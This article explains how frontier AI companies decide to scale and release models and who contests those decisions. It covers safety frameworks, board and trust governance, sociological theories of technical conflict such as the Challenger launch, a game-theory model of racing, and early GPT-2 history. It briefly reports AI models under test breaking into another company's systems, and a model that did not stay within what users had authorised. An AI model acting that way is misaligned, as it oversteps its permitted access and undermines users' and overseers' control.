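# Conflict over the release and scaling of frontier AI models, inside companies and in public

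## How AI companies decide to build and release a model, and who can object

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta. Two kinds of decision shape each model. A scaling decision is a decision to make models more capable by using more computing power, data or training, or a new design. A release decision determines who may use the result, from the company's own staff to anyone who wants to download it.

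Since 2019, employees, directors, investors, customers, rival firms, campaigners, courts and governments have all tried to influence companies' decisions about building and releasing AI models. Contestation means any attempt to change, delay, reverse or speed up such a decision. Many objectors want a company to hold a model back, while others want it released sooner, with fewer restrictions or to more people. How much an objector can achieve depends a good deal on when they object, because some steps in developing and releasing a model are much easier to undo than others.

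### Money, design and pretraining

Training a frontier model takes data centres full of specialised chips, so the first decision is about funding. Executives and directors make it with investors and cloud companies, which are sometimes the same firms. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chipmaker Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Eleven months later, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's reading of the company's share prospectus, put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A company cannot quickly get out of contracts that large, so funding decisions are harder to reverse than most of the technical choices that follow.

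The case for spending so much goes back to a regularity that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured when most of them worked at OpenAI. They trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and recorded each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next fragment of text. Given enough data and a well-chosen model size, the loss L fell as a power of the computing power C:

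L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Under this formula, a tenfold increase in compute (C) reduces the loss to 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, of its previous value, a cut of about 11%. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by about 11% again. To halve the loss, a company would need 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

That exponent is specific to the models and text of 2020. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a floor in the basic scaling law that no amount of compute can get below, and treats the law as a local fit whose slope can vary between settings. Researchers still find approximate power laws in ordinary language models, as in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

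A curve like this makes scaling an investment decision. A company can estimate beforehand how much improvement a budget will buy, but each further step costs far more than the last, and the company has to spend the money before it has the model. Because the estimate covers only the model's loss, investors can't use it to predict which jobs the model will do well enough to sell, and safety staff can't use it to predict which attacks the model could help with. A company that has signed up for years of computing capacity also needs paying customers when the capacity arrives, so the pressure to release can start before a model exists.

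Researchers choose a model's design after testing ideas on small models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that the shape of the network mattered surprisingly little. They could change the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 and barely affect the loss. But design can also affect how much of a model's reasoning people can read, which had become a separate dispute by autumn 2026. Changing the design is easy at this stage, but after the main training run has begun it means starting the run again.

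The main training run is pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) count approval of this run among the consequential go/no-go decisions. They find that these decisions still rest with senior people: chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and Responsible Scaling Officers (Anthropic's title for the person who oversees its safety policy). Those people can stop a run at any time and keep the copies of the model saved so far, but they cannot recover the compute already used.

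### Later training and internal deployment

Later training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. Research leaders decide what to reward and how long to continue. They can return to an earlier copy if a run goes wrong, so problems are easier to recover from than in pretraining, but stopping is still disruptive. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had paused such training for two weeks on models it meant to release, after models under test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It said its largest planned run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays to frontier research. In remarks carried by Business Today's *OpenAI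 to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, OpenAI's Amelia Glaese said that until the runs met the new requirements, people were "unable to proceed with their workloads".

Staff often start using a model well before the public can. This internal deployment matters more now that models do much of the work of building their successors. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026, with humans supervising and approving the results. Managers can withdraw access when something goes wrong, but it may be harder to undo what the model has already done. OpenAI withdrew access to a model built for long tasks after failures that the company's tests had missed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

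Outsiders have little chance to object at this point because they seldom know what developers are doing. California law requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries. A European Union code of practice asks them to describe how they have used a model in developing others. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the law nor the code specifies what information developers should disclose.

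### Testing and sign-off

A company checks test results against its safety framework, a published policy that specifies which capabilities require which safeguards before it proceeds with a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers, with two thresholds for each: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, which must halt until the company has specified safeguards that would be adequate. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without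 human help. OpenAI placed a model at that level for the first time in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*.

Under the same framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. The chief executive's office also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and may decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a release by withholding its advice. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, still includes the advisory group and the board committee. It adds a safety review before a model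 moves from research to internal deployment, and another before public release.

The board committee's power in practice is difficult to judge. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, said in 2025 that the committee could request delays until the company met certain conditions, but would not say whether it had ever done so. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* also quotes Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, who was cautiously optimistic but said the commitments might turn out to be "just the words on paper".

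Employees also have formal ways to raise concerns. At OpenAI they can request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches of the framework. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff report breaches anonymously. These routes inform senior leaders but give nobody below the top a veto. The testers' position can also be uncertain. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI's reply that the team remained.

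At least one company has clearly held back a finished model at this stage. In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) traces the decision to concerns voiced by the company's own researchers. The problem was partly product quality. The model gave up less easily than its predecessors, which users like, but it did not stay reliably enough within what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

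A weakness of safety frameworks is that the companies that write them can also change them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. One company's release can also weaken the case for delay at another. Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it announces the change, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer.

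When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card reporting the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some reporting is now required by law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a safety and security model report, known under California law as a transparency report, which the company prepares in addition to its system cards. A system card gives critics specific claims to dispute, but because it normally appears at launch, it helps them contest the next release more than the current one.

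### Release and withdrawal

Companies can release a model to varying degrees. The narrowest release lets only staff use the model. The company may then admit outside testers, or selected customers whose identity it has checked. A wider release offers general access through an app or a programming interface, with the model running on computers the company controls. Some customers may also get to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. The widest release is open weights, in which the company publishes the model's learned parameters and anyone can run and modify it.

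In a staged release, a company moves along this range in steps and watches the effects of each step before taking the next. With restricted access, it stops partway and offers the model only to chosen users or through a service it controls. Companies can also set different conditions for different users. OpenAI says it might vary rate limits, permission to fine-tune and the release of weights, among other conditions. It treats allowing fine-tuning or publishing a model's weights as a significant change that can call for a new assessment.

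While a model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can watch for misuse, ban users, add restrictions or switch the model off. Switching it off ends access, though it may break products that depend on the model and does not undo what users have already learned or built with it. The developer cannot do any of this once the weights are public, because other people have their own copies. Publishing the weights therefore draws objections that offering the same model as a paid service might not, but it also appeals to people who do not want a company to be able to cut them off.

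### Who chooses the people who decide

A board can overrule a chief executive's decision, so it matters who picks the board. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026. The company's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

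A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and can remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. The trust can't fire the CEO itself and would have to act through the directors it appoints, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the right to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

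Anthropic's shareholders have less say than the size of their investment might suggest. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors, and holders of ordinary shares have the other 49.9%. Shares meant for strategic business partners carry no vote on general matters. The prospectus also warns investors that the company's public-benefit purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense.

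It is less clear whether the trust could resist the founders. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If that is right, the trust mainly checks ordinary investors, and people whose safety objections the founders reject cannot appeal to anyone higher inside the company.

### Interests and means

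Most people with a stake in these decisions have no formal role in them, but they have other ways to try to influence the outcome. The interests below are typical, and individuals often depart from them.

| Actor | Usually wants | Can do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability researchers | Compute for larger runs, few interruptions | Choose designs, run training, leave for a rival |
| Safety staff | Time to test, stronger safeguards | Report results, advise delay, resign, speak publicly |
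| Product teams | Useful models, on schedule | Set launch plans, press for fewer refusals |
| Investors | Growth and returns | Supply or withhold money, vote where shares allow it, sue |
| Cloud partners | Sales of capacity, models to offer customers | Set contract terms, allocate chips, invest |
| Rivals | Customers, staff, a technical lead | Release first, hire people away, agree to common limits |
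| Users | Capable, cheap and dependable access | Pay, complain, switch, sue |
| Campaigners | Delay and binding rules, or open publication | Protest, lobby, litigate, publicise leaks |
| Governments | Security, growth, a lead over other countries | Legislate, test models, restrict exports, buy or refuse to buy |

Some of these actors contest decisions because they want more release or faster scaling. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for a slowdown, and some of the loudest objections came from people who thought a slowdown was a mistake. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, wanted companies to manage the risks themselves and said the warnings were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News. Other opponents argued that limits on research would let China overtake the United States. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of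 Nvidia, dismissed talk of human extinction as "doomsday narratives". Nvidia sells the chips that further scaling requires, and it had by then agreed to invest in Anthropic.

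## Sociological explanations of conflict over technical decisions

Two engineers with the same salary and shares can read the same test result and disagree about whether to launch, so financial interest explains only some of these positions. Sociologists and economists studied such disagreements in spaceflight, nuclear power and missile design long before today's AI companies existed. Some attribute them to the people in charge, others to an organisation's habits, the technology or competition between firms. Their remedies also differ, because sacking a reckless manager does little good if the next one will face the same pressures and make the same decision.

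Much of this work comes back to one well-documented decision, the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) traced the loss to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals had failed to hold back hot gas. Each joint had two rubber-like seals called O-rings, and the secondary ring was meant to hold if the primary leaked. NASA bought the boosters from Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, and managed them from its Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The commission's report reprints testimony from both sides of the argument before the launch.

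On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature at the Florida launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. A later forecast gave 26°F for the launch at 9:38 the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight, in January 1985, had been at about 53°F (12°C). At 5:45 pm Thiokol raised the problem with NASA by telephone. Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay, but Stanley Reinartz, a more senior manager there, heard questions that needed looking into and decided not to tell the next level up.

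A longer teleconference began at 8:45 pm. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that an O-ring has to move into place within a fraction of a second of ignition. He expected it to seal in the first 170 milliseconds, but had much less confidence in the next 160. Cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease around it, and so slow the ring. Boisjoly compared this to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. If the primary ring sealed late, gas could get past it, and by then the secondary ring might no longer be able to seal either.

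The evidence came mainly from two flights. After the cold flight in January 1985, inspectors found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the primary seal. Someone on the line pointed out that gas had also got past a seal in October 1985, at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse. When asked to quantify the danger, he had no numbers and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness".

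Including the flights without damage would have allowed a better comparison. When the commission later counted all the flights, it found O-ring damage on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Thiokol's charts that night did not show this contrast.

Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Larry Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, thought the secondary ring would hold. He also complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the old ones, and that NASA might have to wait until April for warm enough weather.

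At about 10:30 pm Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line but stayed off for thirty. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. Jerry Mason, the senior executive in the room, then said that this had to be a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision. They reasoned that the temperature data were inconclusive and that in tests an O-ring had still sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. When Thiokol came back on the line at 11 pm and recommended launching, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

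Lund later told the commission that he thought things had gone wrong when the burden of proof shifted. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol couldn't, and every gap in the data counted in favour of launching.

At 5 am, Mulloy and Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern but that everyone had agreed there was no problem. The two officials above Marshall in the launch chain heard nothing about the objection. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch.

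### Wrongdoing or habit

Most readers of the commission's findings concluded that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule had knowingly taken a risk and broken rules to do it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan believed this too, and chose the case as an example of organisational misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts how the research for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) changed her mind. She checked the three most controversial alleged rule violations against NASA's own procedures and found that all three actions complied with the rules.

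After serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle boosters, and Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it before every later flight. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident thought he had ignored the constraint. At NASA, however, a constraint triggered an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place. The physicist Richard Feynman was shocked to find the phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but it also appeared on the charts for other shuttle components. Even the 1985 warning of "catastrophe" from the booster engineer Roger Boisjoly used an official category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts, so it sounded less alarming to his colleagues than it does now.

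Vaughan traced the booster decisions from 1977 onwards and kept finding the same sequence. Inspectors found damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. Engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. The shuttle flew again and came back, and that success became a precedent for accepting the same damage, or somewhat more, the next time. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written the earlier analyses. Vaughan calls this process, in which a group gradually comes to accept warning signs as normal, the normalisation of deviance.

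She gives three causes, which she thinks worked only in combination. The repeated decisions built up a shared belief that the risk was acceptable. Engineers and managers had also trained in a profession where tight budgets and deadlines are normal, so trading some safety margin against cost seemed ordinary to both. And NASA's structure obscured how serious the problem was, even for people who knew about the damage. Engineers at the lowest level of review argued all day over thick packages of charts, while the top level covered the same material in ten minutes, from a two-page summary.

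Vaughan's account is unusually well documented. She used more than 122,000 pages of NASA papers and about 9,000 pages of interview transcripts, and reconstructed the teleconference from the accounts of all 34 participants. The commission had only three months, and of the 15 working engineers on the call, it took public testimony only from the seven who had opposed the launch. This made the split between engineers and managers look clearer than it was. NASA was also quite willing to delay. It had already postponed Challenger three times, and the same booster engineers had earlier obtained a two-month delay.

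NASA officials explained that they had resisted because the engineers' data "didn't hold together" (*NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, Los Angeles Times, February 1986). Vaughan reads this as the ordinary standard of argument at NASA, which the engineers shared but could not meet that night.

Vaughan's account is most convincing for the years before the launch. It is harder to accept in full for the final evening, because one executive told another to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and two managers chose what their superiors would hear. Charles Perrow, a sociologist of accidents, objected that she had substituted culture for power. Boisjoly, who read her draft, complained: "You make us sound like puppets." Vaughan replies that people did choose, but that others in the same posts would probably have chosen the same way, so replacing them would not prevent another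 accident. Her 1996 book ends by warning of one, and in 2003 NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after years of treating strikes by loose insulating foam as routine. A single repetition can't prove her theory, but the same pattern recurred after most of the people had changed.

For an AI company, the theory predicts that tolerated failures will grow a little with each model, that the paperwork will be in order, and that most of the staff will sincerely think the release is safe. If leaders were deliberately taking chances, hidden test results and private doubts would be more likely. Telling the two apart takes years of internal records, which outsiders rarely have.

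### Whether good organisation can prevent accidents

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) deals with dangers that nobody sees in time, whereas Vaughan's engineers misjudged a danger they had seen. His leading case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The main pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left their valves shut after maintenance, and a repair tag hid one of the warning lights. A relief valve then stuck open while its indicator suggested that it had closed. The operators, misled about how much water the reactor held, cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was minor or had a backup, but the operators could not make sense of the combination until much of the damage had happened.

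Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable, though not frequent, in systems with two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee. Tight coupling means that one event follows another quickly, leaving little time to intervene. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling requires strict central control, and Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. He recommended abandoning technologies that have both properties and catastrophic potential, including nuclear power.

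A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to contradict Charles Perrow's normal accident theory: air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US Navy aircraft carriers. These ran complex, tightly coupled operations with very few disasters. In high-reliability theory, which grew out of this work, that safety record comes from leaders who put safety first, spare equipment and people, constant rehearsal, and authority that moves to whoever has the relevant knowledge. On a carrier, for example, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong on the flight deck can stop a landing.

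In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the records of US nuclear weapons, which had never detonated accidentally. He expected the more optimistic theory to fit the records better, but he found a string of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth shot at an intruder, probably a bear, on the fence. His alarm also rang at another base, where faulty wiring set off the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

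Critics usually complain that Perrow's theory is hard to refute. A long run without disaster proves little if the accidents are rare by definition, and many famous disasters, including Challenger, turn out to have had a known fault and a warning. His defenders can cite near misses, as Sagan did, because those are common enough to count. High-reliability theory has a selection problem, because its researchers chose organisations that had already succeeded. They replied that they were describing how some organisations manage, and had never promised that others could copy them.

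For AI, the disagreement depends largely on how much practice staff can get. Carrier crews rehearse the same operations for years, but the staff of an AI company get a new model every few months, with abilities they are still discovering, so they have less chance to build up that kind of skill. Perrow's theory would predict incidents in which several small faults combine, including faults in the safeguards themselves. High-reliability theory would predict fewer incidents at companies where junior staff can halt a run and safety teams have spare people and computing power.

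### When a policy and the work drift apart

Both of those theories treat safety rules as attempts to prevent accidents. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations also adopt departments, job titles and procedures because society regards them as proper, and that doing so brings money, trust and legal protection. Their examples include safety departments and No Smoking signs, which help protect a firm from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces the rule. Meyer and Rowan call the beliefs behind such arrangements "myths" because people take the arrangements' usefulness for granted, whether or not they are useful.

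General rules fit particular cases badly, and different outsiders want incompatible things. An organisation that tried to enforce every rule would disrupt its work and create a public record of its own failures. Organisations usually respond by decoupling, which means leaving a gap between formal policy and actual work. Managers delegate to professionals and avoid checking their work closely, goals stay vague, and inspection becomes ceremonial. Outsiders such as boards, accreditors and government agencies often go along with this and accept credentials and categories at face value, because checking would be costly and might unsettle everyone.

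Meyer and Rowan placed organisations on a scale according to how easily others can judge their output, and expected formal policy and daily work to diverge more where output is hard to judge. Buyers and governments can inspect each car, so carmakers have to supervise the actual work fairly closely. The output of schools and research units is much harder to judge. An AI company belongs at both ends of the scale, because a customer can find out in minutes whether a model writes working code but has almost no way to find out whether it is safe. One would therefore expect AI companies to control product quality closely, but to have a looser connection between safety policy and practice. One would also expect their safety frameworks to resemble one another more than their daily work does, and the companies to resist inspections that could expose the gap between policy and practice.

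Decoupling is not necessarily fraud. In Meyer and Rowan's account, staff who believe in a policy often work informally to put it into practice, and that may be the best anyone can do under contradictory demands.

Schneiberg and Lounsbury observe in *Social Movements and the Dynamics of Institutions and Organizations* that theorists in this tradition explain conformity well but often have to invoke an outside shock to explain why an institution changes. The approach also leaves unclear why people would fight so hard over the wording of a largely ceremonial policy. A partial answer is that ceremony creates expectations. Critics can hold a company to a published promise, and the people it hires to fill a safety department may take the job seriously.

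### Leaving, objecting and organising

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines what those people can do about it. The book grew out of a puzzle about Nigerian railways, whose service stayed bad even though lorries were competing hard for their freight. Hirschman argued that the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways had lost the people most likely to complain, while public funds cushioned them against the lost revenue. He called leaving "exit" and objecting from within "voice". Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes people put off leaving and try to improve things first. Voice carries more weight when the person objecting could plausibly leave.

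Thiokol's engineers could voice objections and did, but within limits. Boisjoly stopped arguing partly because he accepted that managers had the right to take an engineer's advice and then decide. Bob Ebeling, who had called the first meeting that afternoon, did not confront the managers at all. Ten years later he said he should have done more, according to the Online Ethics Center.

AI researchers can leave their jobs more easily than most people because rival laboratories compete to hire them. Hirschman's argument suggests that those who worry most about safety will leave first, and that internal objections will then weaken. But a dangerous model could still harm researchers who have left, and Hirschman saw that people have a reason to stay when leaving would not protect them. He also saw that this reason could become an excuse. American officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in their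 posts, and as the policy got worse, each could more easily believe that he was preventing something even worse by staying.

Mass emigration from East Germany in 1989 helped set off protests by those who stayed. Hirschman had mostly treated exit as weakening voice, but in a 1993 essay he accepted that the two can reinforce each other. In companies, much may depend on how people leave. A researcher who resigns publicly and gives reasons uses both exit and voice, while contracts that penalise criticism should lead to quiet departures from which outsiders learn very little.

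Hirschman wrote mainly about individual choices, while Zald and Berger (1978), in *Social Movements in Organizations*, study collective action and compare conflict inside a corporation to politics inside a nation. They distinguish coups, bureaucratic insurgencies and mass movements by the number of participants and their position in the hierarchy, goals and tactics. In a coup, a small group near the top removes the leader. In a bureaucratic insurgency, typically middle-ranking staff try to change a policy or programme over which they have no authority. In a mass movement, large numbers of lower-ranking staff may petition, strike or refuse to work.

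Grievances alone do not produce any of these. People also need resources, such as time, allies, ways to reach one another and some protection from punishment. Kurzman's *Organizational Opportunity* cites both voice and Zald and Berger's idea as evidence against the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law" that every organisation ends up controlled by a small elite. At an AI company, coups would probably come from directors and senior executives, insurgencies from safety teams and petitions from the wider staff. All three should be more likely when skilled staff are scarce.

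The comparison with a nation is flawed because a company can dismiss its employees. Zald and Berger can account for this by treating dismissal as another of management's resources, one that is weaker when staff would be hard to replace. But their article proposed illustrative hypotheses, so the support for them has to come from cases that others have studied since.

### Disagreement about what the technology is

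Besides disagreeing about how to handle a technology, the parties may disagree about what it is for and whether it works. Pinch and Bijker, in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), developed this idea from studies of solar physics and the early bicycle. The high-wheeled bicycle suited well-off young men who wanted speed and sport, but other people thought it dangerous because riders fell off. The air-filled tyre was also contentious. According to *The Social Construction*, a summary of the study, some people saw it as a cure for vibration, some as a way to go faster, and others as an ugly thing that made the bicycle slip sideways.

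Pinch and Bijker call this variety of meanings interpretive flexibility. It ends in closure, when the important groups stop seeing a problem and one design comes to seem obvious. Closure can happen without anyone solving the original problem. Sporting cyclists, who were not bothered by vibration, laughed at the air tyre as a remedy for it, but accepted the tyre once riders using it began to win races. The familiar bicycle, with its low wheels, diamond frame, rear chain and air tyres, took 19 years to emerge and had become standard by 1898. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* describes a further stage, in which the analyst connects closure to the wider society.

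A language model may be open to even more interpretations than a bicycle. People can see the same system as a product, a research tool, a weapon or a step towards something uncontrollable, and "safe" means something different in each case. A dispute about release will probably end when enough influential people accept one description of the problem, perhaps while the test results are still ambiguous.

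Critics question how the approach decides who counts as influential. It began with the groups that took part in shaping a technology, so it could easily miss people who never had a say. *The Social Construction of Technology* proposes fixing this by adding concepts from organisational sociology and political economy, so that the analyst can see how social structure limits the choice of designs. In AI, that would mean asking who owns the data centres before asking what users think.

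How sure people are also varies with their position. MacKenzie's research on nuclear missile guidance systems, described in *The Certainty Trough* (1998), suggests that trust in a technology does not simply rise with knowledge of it. Engineers who produced the accuracy figures had doubts because they knew how much judgement had gone into them. Managers and users, who were committed to the programme but saw only the finished numbers, had fewer doubts. Outsiders and supporters of rival systems again had large doubts. The title refers to the dip that managers and users form on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

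Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Yet Vaughan's records show that the two groups agreed for years that the booster joint that later failed on Challenger was an acceptable risk, so a difference in general confidence need not lead to conflict over a particular decision. If the same pattern holds in an AI company, the people who run safety tests will be less certain of the results than the executives who quote them.

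MacKenzie's curve describes how far people trust specific claims about a technology, and someone can be very excited about a model while thinking its safety tests are poor. The curve could therefore hold even if, as a sceptic might object, AI researchers are often the keenest believers in their own models. A sceptic might also object that the curve is only a sketch.

### Rivals and the incentive to race

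An economist could accept much of this and still argue that companies release early mainly because their rivals will, and that sensible, well-informed people would do the same. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to develop a model slowly or fast. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

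If company B goes slow, company A gets a payoff of 4 by going fast and 3 by going slow. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by going slow. Going fast is better for A either way, and the same holds for B. Both therefore go fast and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both went slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A simple promise to slow down doesn't solve it, because each company would gain by breaking the promise even if it trusted the other to keep it.

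Now lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5. A law might do this through fines, or customers by avoiding a reckless company, or executives might come to believe that a rushed model could ruin them. If B goes slow, A now does better to go slow as well, since 3 beats 2.5. If B goes fast, A should still go fast. Both outcomes are now stable, and the choice depends on trust. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will go slow:

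Expected payoff from going slow: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Expected payoff from going fast: 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Going slow is better for A when 1.5p is greater than 1, so A has to be more than two-thirds sure that B will go slow too. Verification can raise that confidence. It can also limit the harm of misplaced trust, because a company that quickly catches its rival racing can speed up before it falls far behind. If that raises the payoff for being the only slow company from 1 to 1.75, A needs to be only one-third sure.

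Repetition can help even with the original payoffs. Suppose each company slows for as long as the other does, and races permanently once the other cheats. A company that cheats gains 1 now, by getting 4 instead of 3, and loses 1 in every later round, by getting 2 instead of 3. If the rounds go on indefinitely, cheating brings no net gain to a company that values each round at least half as much as the one before it. This reasoning fails if a single lead could be decisive. Executives who expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, may think there will be no later round in which anyone could punish them.

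The model's weakness is that someone has to supply the payoffs. One executive may think racing alone is worth 4 while a colleague thinks it is worth 2.5, and sociologists study how one estimate comes to prevail. The model also wrongly treats each company as a single player. It still yields a useful prediction, which is that a company's pace should depend on what its rivals do and on what it can check about them. The clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's comparably dangerous release fits that prediction.

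### Rival predictions

Several of these explanations could be true of one company at once, but they lead to different expectations, and evidence could count against any of them.

| Explanation | What one would expect at an AI company | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate wrongdoing | Leaders hide results that worry them and break their own rules | Records of sincere belief and properly followed rules |
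| Normalisation of deviance | Staff tolerate slightly worse failures with each release | Standards that hold or tighten after warnings |
| Normal accidents | Small faults combine, some of them in the safeguards | Serious incidents that mostly have one known cause |
| High reliability | Fewer incidents where junior staff can stop work | No difference between such companies and others |
| Exit, voice and loyalty | The most worried staff leave first, and objections inside fade | Objections inside grow after people leave |
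| Decoupling | Similar policies, differing practice, resistance to inspection | Policies that regularly stop profitable releases |
| Movements inside organisations | Tactics vary with rank, and scarce staff organise more | Staff organise just as much when they are easy to replace |
| Interpretive flexibility and closure | Disputes end when influential groups accept one view of the problem | Disputes that end only when test results settle them |
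| Certainty trough | Testers doubt safety results more than executives do | Executives who are as doubtful as the testers |
| Strategic incentives | Pace follows rivals, and slows when companies can check on each other | Companies that slow down alone at a lasting cost |

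## 2019–2021: GPT-2, publication norms and the first splits inside labs

In 2019 AI researchers expected one another to publish their code and trained models along with their papers. Other scientists needed both to check a result, as Shevlane explains in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews. The custom also let anyone download an advanced system and use it for anything. OpenAI departed from this custom on 14 February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but refused to publish the full version. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, this was the first time a major research group was known to have kept AI work secret on safety grounds.

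### Nine months of GPT-2

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for several paragraphs, often coherently. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half its attempts were reasonable. It also made mistakes about the physical world, such as describing fires burning under water.

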